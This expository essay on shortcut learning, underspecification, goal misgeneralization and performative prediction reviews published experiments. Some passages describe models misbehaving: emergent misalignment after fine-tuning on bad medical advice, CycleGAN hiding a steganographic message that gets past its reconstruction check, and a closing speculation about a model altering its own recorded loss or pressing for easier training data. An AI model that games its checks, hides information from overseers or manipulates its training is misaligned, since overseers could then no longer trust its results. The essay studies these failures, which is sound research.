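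Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in FlanV2, a real instruction-tuning collection that fits its examples to fixed templates. They tested OLMo-2-7B, which is known to have trained on FlanV2, on labelling tweets by sentiment, and sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. On reworded versions, the model scored 85% for the templates it had got right and 48% for the others. A model that was erratic about wording for any reason would tend to show a gap like this, so the result is weaker evidence of a learned artifact than the controlled experiment.

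Pretraining data may contain such links on a larger scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) proposes a causal account in which selection bias ties the events mentioned in a text to particular answers, and the model carries the association into later tasks. For example, if people mostly wrote about a medical procedure when it went wrong, a model that predicted their writing well would predict that the procedure goes wrong. The account is an assumption about how the data arose and does not establish how often this happens.

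### Puzzles that nobody needed solved

In self-supervised learning from images, designers often train a network on a "pretext task" whose answers can be obtained from the images themselves. They have no use for these answers, but hope that the network will have to learn about objects to find them, and that its internal features will then help with other tasks.

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict which of eight positions one patch of a photograph occupied relative to a neighbouring patch. A network can do this by recognising a cat's ear and nose, or by following a line that continues from one patch into the other. To discourage the second method, the researchers left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and shifted each one slightly at random.

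The network also used colour to locate patches. A camera lens bends light of different wavelengths by different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the image towards the centre. The resulting fringes of green and magenta show where on the lens a patch came from. Once a network can place both patches, it can work out their relative position without recognising what they show. To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a single patch's coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth overstates the network's accuracy, but the same measure rose to 0.321 after the researchers suppressed the green–magenta differences, so the fringes had helped it locate patches. Their other remedy was to drop two of the three colour channels at random.

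Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, measured how much such clues harm the learned features. Their network saw nine shuffled tiles from a photograph and had to identify the arrangement from a fixed list. They call a solution a shortcut if it helps with the puzzle but not with the tasks the features were meant for. To make shortcuts harder, they left gaps between the tiles, equalised brightness and contrast, and shifted the colour channels by small random amounts. They removed each precaution in turn, then reused the features to detect objects in photographs.

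| Precaution removed | Puzzle accuracy | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 52.6 |
| Colour shifts | 89% | 51.1 |
| Equalised brightness and contrast | 90% | 43.5 |
| Gaps between tiles | 98% | 47.7 |

Each removal made the network better at the puzzle and its features worse for detection. The size of the gain did not predict the size of the loss, since removing the equalisation added only two points to puzzle accuracy but harmed detection the most. A designer who chose among these versions by puzzle accuracy would have picked the one without gaps. Removing a precaution also makes the puzzle easier, so the networks were not solving the same puzzle, and the comparison shows that the easier puzzle was a worse target.

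The hospital network gives wrong answers at a third hospital, but the puzzle network's answers are correct, and matching edges is a good way to solve a jigsaw. The puzzle network's designers cared about the features inside it, which the loss doesn't measure. Training on that loss could serve their goal only as long as learning about objects was the easiest way to lower it.

Finding every such clue by hand is laborious, so Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a second network to find and remove them. They reasoned that a clue that is easy to exploit should also be easy to erase. The second network, which they call a lens, makes small changes to each image to raise the first network's loss on the pretext task, with a penalty for every pixel it alters. The first network meanwhile learns to solve the task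 on the altered images.

They tested the idea by planting shortcuts in small photographs. The pretext task was to predict how far each picture had been rotated, and a tiny arrow in the corner revealed the answer. A simple classifier using the resulting features recognised the ten kinds of object 17.8% of the time, compared with 81.8% when the training pictures had no arrow. With the arrow present and the lens added, accuracy rose to 76.8%. Planted colour fringes gave a similar result, with 19.3% accuracy without the lens and 73.5% with it. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, where other precautions were already in place, the lens added between 1.8 and 3.7 percentage points across four pretext tasks.

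The lens targets whatever features are easy to use, including some the designers wouldn't reject. It concealed watermarks, but it also altered the eyes and noses of dogs, because a face shows which way up a picture is. Minderer and colleagues argue that nobody can call a shortcut useless in advance, since even a watermark is useful if the task is to detect watermarks. They therefore combine features from the original and altered images to avoid losing information.

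### Fitting the data or finding a loophole

The claim that the learner merely fitted what it was given depends on treating the examples as the definition of the task. On this view, the designers asked for the most probable label for inputs from a certain source, and the network supplied it. The hospital example supports this view because even a perfect statistician with unlimited scans would have used the marker. The argument requires no assumptions about the network's knowledge or goals. But it can't rest on the fact that training rewarded the behaviour, because the points in CoastRunners also rewarded circling in the lagoon. Anyone who excuses the hospital network but says that the boat exploited its reward needs a further premise, for instance that exploitation requires actions that change what gets scored.

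Calling a dataset artifact a loophole assumes that the task exists apart from the examples, with a boundary between fair and unfair evidence. That boundary is easy to state in natural language inference, where the task concerns the relation between two sentences, so a rule that ignores one of them is not performing it. Doersch and colleagues tried to enforce a boundary by separating the patches, but the network could still use the colour fringes. The boundary is much harder to draw for the hospital marker, since base rates are fair evidence for some purposes. Calling an artifact a loophole also assumes that the learner could have solved the task as intended. The jigsaw network reached 88% with every precaution in place, so the knowledge its designers hoped for was at least partly learnable.

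Neither reading justifies saying that a network acted strategically. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were really smelling the paint, and write that the rats had "tricked the researchers". But the rats only had to follow a smell that led to a reward. Likewise, none of these experiments shows that a network represented how training scored it. The data also stayed fixed, which leaves only exploitation by selection.

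The two readings are compatible in that weak sense. When an artifact lowers the best achievable loss and the designers want a model that works without it, the target is wrong, and training exploits that gap by selecting parameters that use the artifact. The jigsaw is the most similar case to the boat race, because its designers valued the score only as a stand-in for something else, as OpenAI's researchers did with the game's points.

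## Why does a network pick a shortcut when the data allow other rules?

A network trained on the pictures of stars and moons relied on location, even though location, unlike the hospital marker, gave it no advantage over the intended rule. The labels were correct, and the shortcut and the intended rule both reached the lowest possible loss. This is an example of underspecification, in which several rules fit the training signal equally well, so the signal does not determine which one the network learns.

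*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example from the early weeks of an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. Infections then grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and early data determine only that rate. If the rate is 0.2 per day, an infectious period of 10 days with β = 0.3 fits the data as well as a period of 2.5 days with β = 0.6. But at the peak of the epidemic, the 10-day version has 30% of the population infected at once, compared with only 6% in the 2.5-day version. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the initial value of D.

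### Fifty networks with the same score

In the same paper, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and other random elements of training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50,000 pictures, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points on the pixelated set, so the networks must have learned to process pictures differently. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

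Only the spread among the 50 copies is evidence of underspecification, because the large fall in accuracy was common to all of them and could have another cause. D'Amour and colleagues call a failure "structural" when the best predictor for the training source has to use a misleading feature, as with the hospital marker. Retraining with a new seed should then reproduce the same defect. A small spread is weaker evidence against underspecification, because a learner with a strong preference might pick the same rule every time even when several are equally good.

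Seeds can also affect how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times, then fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 final models' judgements correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested, for a range of professions, whether each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

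### Two rules for forming a question

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because researchers can write sentences on which two rules agree and others on which they conflict. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In English, the main auxiliary verb moves to the front, but moving whichever auxiliary comes first often gives the same result. The rules conflict on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", and moving the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data included only questions on which the rules agree.

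All the models scored 100% on new questions of that kind. Their behavior on the conflicting sentences depended on a second task, copying statements. When the copied statements had no clause in the middle, or when there was no copying task, none of the 50 seeds produced a model that had learned the English rule. When all the copied statements had such a clause, most models learned the rule. Copying gives no evidence about which verb to move in a question, but it probably made sentence structure useful for predicting the next word, so the models learned most of what the English rule requires.

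When the copied statements were a mixture, some runs kept switching between rules during training, and every run that settled scored either 0% or 100% on the conflicting sentences. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per setting in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100% but some scored 0%, so the extra layers made the models more consistent without determining which rule they followed.

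### Features that are easy to extract

Researchers have identified several biases that affect which rule a network learns. One is simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple rules first. For example, networks tend to learn a feature with a linear relationship to the label before one that requires a nonlinear calculation.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how "available" it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from two hidden features that indicated the correct label 90% and 85% of the time, and made the less predictive one 64 times as large in the input. Deep networks relied on the amplified feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Availability can therefore lead a network to learn a rule that predicts new examples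 less well than the best one, not just affect its choice between equally predictive rules.

Linear models showed little of this bias. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units introduced it, and deeper networks showed more of it. In a version with pictures, an image classifier relied on the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better. This may help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph instead of the object in front of it.

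### How cross-entropy can favour the worse feature

Simplicity bias mainly describes early training and does not explain why a network fails to switch later to a feature that predicts better. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a case in which one feature predicts perfectly.

Each example in the experiment has a label of +1 or −1 and 300 inputs. One input, the stable feature, equals the label. Another, the shortcut, has the same sign as the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The remaining 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples got all of them right. On test examples where the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, although the stable feature alone would have given 100%.

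1. The shortcut gets a head start. In the first step from zero, each weight changes in proportion to the average product of its input and the label, which is 8 for the shortcut and 1 for the stable feature. Because the shortcut input is also ten times as large, it then contributes 80 times as much to the model's score.
2. The shortcut classifies about 900 examples correctly and gets about 100 wrong. Puli and colleagues call these 100 the leftover group. Their loss is high, so training continues to correct them.
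3. The model can correct a leftover example by relying more on the stable feature or by memorising the example's noise. Weights that match one example's pattern of random numbers raise the score of that example considerably, while their effects on other examples largely cancel out.
4. Even after every example is correct, more confident answers still lower the cross-entropy, so the weights keep growing. Earlier mathematical work showed that their direction approaches the "max-margin" solution. An example's margin is its score multiplied by its label, and this solution gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

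That criterion can favour the shortcut when the leftover group is small. With 1,000 examples, five of them leftovers, and 900 noise inputs, a weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1, and the squared weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut instead gives 995 examples a margin of 3 and the five leftovers a margin of −3. Noise weights that match the five leftovers' patterns can raise each leftover's margin by about 5, to about 2, while typically changing the other margins by only about 0.4. The squared weights then add up to 0.23, with 0.09 from the shortcut and 0.14 from the noise.

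Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution very probably depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when there are few enough leftovers, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut. This can happen even if the model has fewer parameters than examples. The memorised noise doesn't help on fresh examples. In their experiment, the model got about 90% of fresh examples right when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% when it didn't.

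The experiment is therefore partly a case of overfitting. With unlimited data, a model that uses only the stable feature would have the lowest cross-entropy. Even an ordinary test set, where the shortcut is right 90% of the time, would expose the problem, since the model would score about 84% instead of 100%. In the star pictures, however, location and shape would predict the label equally well on any number of pictures from the same source.

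The noise inputs may also explain why this linear model went wrong when Hermann and colleagues' linear models showed little bias. Their data contained only the two features, so a linear model had no other inputs it could use to memorise exceptions.

Changing the loss can change which rule the model learns. Puli and colleagues designed losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough, which pushes all examples towards similar margins. The stable feature can produce similar margins, but the shortcut can't because it pushes the margins of the two groups in opposite directions. They tested these losses on Waterbirds, an image dataset where 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss. They used only two seeds, but the improvement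 was similar on two other datasets.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that margins are not the only reason networks learn shortcuts. They prove for linear networks that a feature shared by more examples is learned faster and keeps more influence after training. In a simple version with squared-error loss, the weight on a group's feature is π/(π + σ²), where π is the group's share of the data and σ² is the variance within groups. When σ² is 0.5, a group with 47.5% of the examples gets a weight of 0.49 and a group with 2.5% gets 0.05. With almost no variance, both weights would be close to 1. Controlling the margins does not necessarily remove this imbalance.

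### Preferences in large language models

Larger models have shortcut preferences too. Shaib and colleagues ran an experiment that tied each type of fact to a sentence structure. Putting a fact in another type's structure reduced accuracy from 93% to 42% in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 92% to 51% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The drop in the 13-billion-parameter model was at least as large, so greater size did not help. But the structure was a real clue in those data, so this is only a partial example of a free choice between rules.

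A closer match is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area can start giving harmful answers in many others. *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, an online research update, describes fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions, though nothing in the medical examples indicated how it should answer the general ones.

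The researchers found a narrower solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became generally misaligned. The general solution had a lower training loss with smaller changes to the parameters, and random disturbances to those changes harmed it less.

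The two solutions therefore did not have exactly the same loss. In a discussion of the result, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and incurs a high loss when it fails to. For example, if the general model always gives the recorded word a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.693. A narrow model that gives the word a probability of 0.55 in 98% of cases but 0.001 in the other 2% has a lower loss in most cases but a higher average loss, 0.724. This explanation is untested, and a commenter objects that models are very good at recognising medical questions.

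*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the published version of this work, reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict emergent misalignment. The preferences of large models are evidently hard to predict, and they may also be less stable than the experiment suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow fine-tuning also produced misalignment, and a few good examples at first seemed to remove it almost immediately. Most of that apparent recovery came from differences in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

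### The agent that ignored the coin

The same thing happens in systems that act towards a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent had been rewarded only for collecting the coin, so the reward was correct.

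In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define such failures as cases in which a model could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but competently pursues another goal that also fitted its training. They say a model has a goal if its behaviour looks like an effective way of doing something, whether or not the model represents that goal internally or wants anything. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected penalties, doing worse than an agent that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

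Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression contained two unknown variables, and the model had to ask the user for their values before answering. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns. But when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering correctly. The ten examples fit both the rule "ask about each unknown" and the rule "ask at least one question, then answer".

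This case counts as training only in a loose sense, because the examples were in the prompt and did not change the model's parameters. The prompt also told Gopher to give the value once all the variables were known, so the instructions were less ambiguous than the examples. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to display the failure, so the cases show that it can happen but not how common it is.

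### Is this a third category?

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs even though the specification is correct. They describe the feedback as "underspecified," in contrast to specification gaming, where the feedback itself is wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. For example, a game in which every training level has its coin at the end is ambiguous between "collect the coin" and "go to the end."

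By the definitions used here, the coin agent's failure is neither target misspecification nor exploitation. The intended agent ties for the highest reward, whereas in the boat race, circling earns more than finishing. Going to the end earns no more than collecting the coin, so the agent gains nothing by pursuing the wrong goal. In a similar experiment, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports agents that competently pursued a proxy goal that the researchers had never used in training.

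A critic can reply that the designers chose the levels as well as the reward. When the coin is always at the end of the level, "go to the end" fits the training data as well as "collect the coin" does, so the specification was incomplete and the target was wrong after all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives this view some support, since it attributes goal misspecification in many cases to underspecification, although it treats the coin's reward as correctly specified. The omission was also avoidable, because Shah and colleagues found that training on more varied CoinRun levels prevented the failure.

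This objection would apply to every finite dataset, because each one leaves open a choice between rules. Suppose each input consists of 20 yes-or-no answers, which can occur in 1,048,576 combinations. Correct yes-or-no labels for a million of them still leave 48,576 combinations unlabelled, so 2^48,576 different rules fit the data perfectly. If an open choice makes a target misspecified, all machine learning has misspecified targets, and the term no longer distinguishes the coin agent from the boat.

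The critic could call a target misspecified only when it fails to rule out alternatives that the designers should have foreseen, and a coin that never moves is a good candidate. But the classification would then depend on how careful the designers were, so the same levels and reward would count as correctly specified for a team that could not have known better. Comparing models' scores with unlimited data gives a more consistent answer. The intended boat agent scores lower than the one that exploits the reward, while the intended coin agent ties with the one that learned the shortcut. This is a good reason to treat underspecification as a separate category.

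The boundary between a flawed objective and a learner's inductive bias depends partly on what the loss includes. Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule fit the data equally well, but the shortcut needs smaller weights. If the loss includes a penalty for large weights, the shortcut has the lower loss, so the objective itself favours the wrong model. Without the penalty, gradient descent may still reach much the same network, and the cause would then be the learner's inductive bias.

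Sometimes it is unclear whether the training data fitted the shortcut and the intended rule equally well. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the advice on stealing to a refusal, the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed about such answers, and Shah and colleagues leave the case unclassified.

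## When can a network influence its own score?

A classifier that relies on a photograph's background or on colour fringes only uses information in its input. A network can exploit its score through influence only if its outputs affect whatever scores them or the data it receives later.

To learn to influence its own score, a network needs a channel for doing so and training that gives it credit for what it does through that channel. Gradient descent gives that credit when the loss is calculated through the channel. It can't do so when the channel runs through people or markets, because gradients can't be calculated through them. But someone who compares several models by their later results may still end up favouring those that made their own task easier.

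### A message hidden in a map

Training a network to translate one kind of image into another normally takes matched pairs, such as an aerial photograph and a map of the same place. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which needs only unmatched collections of photographs and maps. One network, F, turns photographs into maps, and another, G, turns maps into photographs. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones.

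The training combines two losses. The adversarial loss penalises F and G when the discriminators classify their images as generated. This makes the maps look real, but F could also achieve a low loss by turning a photograph of a forest into a convincing map of a harbour. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, with ten times the weight of the adversarial loss. It is the average of |G(F(x)) − x|, the pixel-by-pixel difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction, plus the same quantity for maps. They compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back, which should give the original sentence.

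The analogy fails when one side holds more information than the other. Suppose half the roofs in the photographs have a brightness of 100 and half have a brightness of 200, on a scale of 256 levels, and a correct map shows them all in the same grey. G then has to guess each roof's brightness, with an average error of at least 50. If F makes the map one level lighter wherever the roof is bright, G can restore both kinds exactly, and a discriminator could penalize this only if it detected a difference of one level in 256. Maps with a hidden message can therefore have a lower total loss than maps without one, however many photographs the training set contains, so the target is wrong and the network reaches the unintended solution by influence.

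Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which CycleGAN's networks hid the dots on a white roof in this way. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) reported it in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, and its reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals, even for photographs outside the training set. Amplifying the contrast in parts of a generated map that looked uniform revealed a fine pattern.

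They then damaged the generated maps to find out what G relied on. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 grey levels in 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more smoothly across the image had little effect. G evidently reconstructed most of the photograph from the faint pattern rather than from the map's visible roads and buildings.

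In another test, they edited a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to a map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree, so the code seems to depend on the rest of the picture.

Chu and colleagues compare the training to an adversarial attack, a search for a small change to a network's input that makes the network produce an output the attacker chose. They carried out such an attack on G. Starting from an arbitrary map, they used gradient descent to adjust it, minimising the difference between G's output and a photograph they had picked in advance. The adjusted map still looked like the original, but G turned it into the chosen photograph. The cycle-consistency loss measures the same difference, with F supplying the map,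 so training F amounts to training it to generate attacks.

An ordinary adversarial attack leaves the victim's parameters fixed, but CycleGAN also trains G, which lowers the loss by becoming easier to steer with small changes to the map. Chu and colleagues describe this as cooperation. Their evidence is that their own attack needed smaller changes to a map as training went on. Neither network needs to represent how training scores it. The loss calculation runs from F through the map into G, so gradient descent can adjust F's encoding and G's decoding together.

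The hidden message also makes the cycle-consistency loss a poor check on the translation. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) shows a video game scene in which CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly.

One remedy is to remove the message before G receives it. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoiser between the two networks to strip out faint and fine detail. According to *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023), the denoiser's parameters stay fixed during training, and it acts only on the cycle-consistency loss. Fixing the parameters seems wise, because a denoiser that trained alongside F and G could learn to let the message through. Porav and colleagues used the method to turn daytime street scenes into night-time ones, which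 they used to train networks that label the parts of a scene. These images worked better as training data than images from the standard CycleGAN and two other translation methods, MUNIT and DRIT.

Bashkirova and colleagues instead added random noise to the translated image. They tested this on pictures of two animated actors performing the same actions, where each picture has an exact counterpart and F does not have to hide information. Sensitivity to noise still fell from 6.5 to 1.1, and translation error fell from 32.5 to 22.2. Training with noise should lower sensitivity to it, so the drop in translation error is better evidence that the defence improved the translation.

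Both remedies narrow the channel, but G is still trained to restore details that a map can't show. Chu and colleagues suggest storing these details openly, for example in an extra layer of the map image, so that training would reward F less for hiding them in the visible layers. *StegoGAN* (2024) deliberately uses the hiding where two kinds of image don't match one to one.

### Targets that a network makes for itself

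F and G are separate networks, but a single network can also affect its own target. In one family of self-supervised methods, a program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network turns each copy into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the loss measures how far apart the two lists are. The designers hope this will force the network to recognise what the copies have in common. However, if the network outputs the same list for every picture, the loss is zero and the representation is useless, a failure called representation collapse.

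Collapse is easier to achieve than a hidden code, because the network's output is itself the target. A one-parameter model shows how collapse happens and how to prevent it. Suppose each copy x is a picture's true brightness, measured from the average, plus noise that differs between copies. The brightness has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The representation is wx, where w is the only weight.

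1. The loss is (wx₁ − wx₂)², which averages 0.5w². Its gradient is w, so gradient descent shrinks w to zero.
2. A "stop-gradient" tells the program to treat the target, wx₂, as a constant when it works out the gradient. The average gradient falls to 0.5w, so w still shrinks, only more slowly.
3. Now add a predictor, a second weight p that turns one copy's representation into a guess at the other's. The best value is p = 0.8, because part of any extreme reading is noise that the other copy won't share. With this predictor and the stop-gradient, the average gradient for w is 2pw(1.25p − 1), which is zero. Nothing pushes the network towards collapse.
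4. With the predictor but no stop-gradient, the gradient is 0.9w, and w shrinks again.

SimSiam, a method that Chen and He introduced in 2020, uses both devices. On ImageNet, a simple classifier trained on SimSiam's representations reached 67.7% accuracy. Without the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the representations of different pictures became identical, and accuracy was 0.1%, the chance level for 1,000 classes. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1%. BYOL, an earlier method from DeepMind, also has a predictor and a stop-gradient, and it computes its targets using a slowly updated average of the network's earlier parameters. The one-weight model explains why the pressure to collapse can disappear, but not why the resulting representations are so useful.

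Contrastive methods prevent collapse by making the network pick out a picture's other copy from among copies of different pictures, which it can't do if it represents them all the same way. With 256 candidates, a constant output gives each a probability of 1/256, for a cross-entropy loss of 5.55 nats, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, predicts the representation of one copy of a picture from that of another, without a stop-gradient or contrasting examples. It adds a penalty that pushes the representations of different pictures towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction, which a constant output doesn't have.

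A network that gives every input the same output still minimizes SimSiam's loss, but SimSiam stops gradient descent from adjusting the target to match the prediction. A developer who judged SimSiam by its loss alone would therefore rank a collapsed network above a useful one. Contrastive methods and LeJEPA let gradients flow through both the prediction and the target, but change the loss so that constant outputs no longer score best.

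### Predictions that change the outcome

A network's predictions can also influence its score through their effects outside the computer. The proof that accurate probabilities have the lowest expected cross-entropy assumes that the frequencies don't depend on the prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study cases where predictions change the frequencies. In one example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes default more likely.

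Suppose that, for one group of applicants, the default rate is 16% plus a fifth of the rate the bank predicts. The bank scores its predictions by squared error.

| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 0.160 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.178 |

Only the 20% prediction comes true, but predicting 10% has a lower expected error because it leads to cheaper loans and fewer defaults, and rarer defaults are easier to predict. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the model that predicts 20% is "performatively stable", because retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. The model that predicts 10% is "performatively optimal", because it has the lowest loss when its effect on the data is included.

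Retraining leads to the stable prediction in this case. A bank that starts by predicting 10% observes 18% defaults, then predicts 18% and observes 19.6%, and its predictions continue towards 20%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss curves steeply enough around its minimum.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study what a forecaster would report if it maximised its score while accounting for its own influence on the outcome. They call a prediction a fixed point if it is accurate once the forecaster has announced it. They prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, another report can score better than the fixed point, even when the world responds to the forecast weakly enough for there to be only one fixed point. Under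 fairly mild conditions, if the world's response is a randomly chosen smooth function, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the forecast is accurate at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.325 nats. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.252 nats, for a forecast of about 97%, which makes the probability of a run about 94%. A forecaster that minimised its expected loss would therefore overstate the danger slightly and make a run very likely, even though a forecast of 10% would have given the bank a 90% chance of avoiding one.

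Choosing another scoring rule only partly solves the problem. With two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design rules that make the highest-scoring report as accurate as they like, if they know a limit on how strongly the world responds to the report. Those rules weight accuracy far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical for training a model or paying an expert. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

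Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, with a median distance of 0.076. If only two of the probabilities were wrong, a distance of 0.10 would mean that each was off by about 7 percentage points. They call these toy settings, and how strongly real forecasts affect their outcomes varies widely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy, in which several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. If a forecast makes the world more predictable, rivals can benefit too, so a predictor gains no advantage by changing the outcome.

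### What gradient descent leaves out

The best-scoring report matters only if training looks for it. In the bank example, let L be the expected loss, p the prediction and q the default rate. Because q depends on p, a small change in p alters the loss in two ways:

dL/dp = ∂L/∂p + (∂L/∂q)(dq/dp).

The first term is the effect of the prediction on the loss when the data stay fixed, and the second is its effect through the data. At a prediction of 20%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so lowering the prediction would reduce the loss. Ordinary training calculates only the first term, so it stays at 20%. CycleGAN's training, by contrast, also calculates the effect of F on the loss through G. SimSiam uses a stop-gradient to remove the part of the gradient that runs through the target.

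Some alignment researchers use this omission to argue that predictive training is safe. Gradient descent only makes a language model more likely to guess the word that is already in the text. Suppose the model output a plea for easier data. The plea would be a bad prediction of that word, so the next update would make it less likely. The update would not account for any benefit from easier data later, provided that the developers fix the training data and their order in advance.

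The same researchers extend the argument to hardware faults. A program can sometimes corrupt neighbouring memory by repeatedly reading the same cells, and a model might in principle alter its recorded loss this way. Backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients, uses the intended formula for the loss, so the gradients don't account for the physical side effects of running it. If a model happened to start altering its recorded loss, training with backpropagation would be as likely to remove the behaviour as to strengthen it, whereas trial and error on the recorded loss would keep and refine it. This is a reason to prefer backpropagation, but it doesn't rule out the problem, because corrupted memory could also change the gradients.

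Critics have objected that a trained network might show this behaviour even if the loss doesn't reward it. Training selects a whole network, and the simplest one that predicts well might also plan ahead in the real world. Defenders reply that predicting a hidden word doesn't require acting in the world, so an ability to plan there would add needless complexity. The critics think the ability might come with skills that prediction does need, such as building models of the world and searching over strategies. Neither side has settled the matter by experiment.

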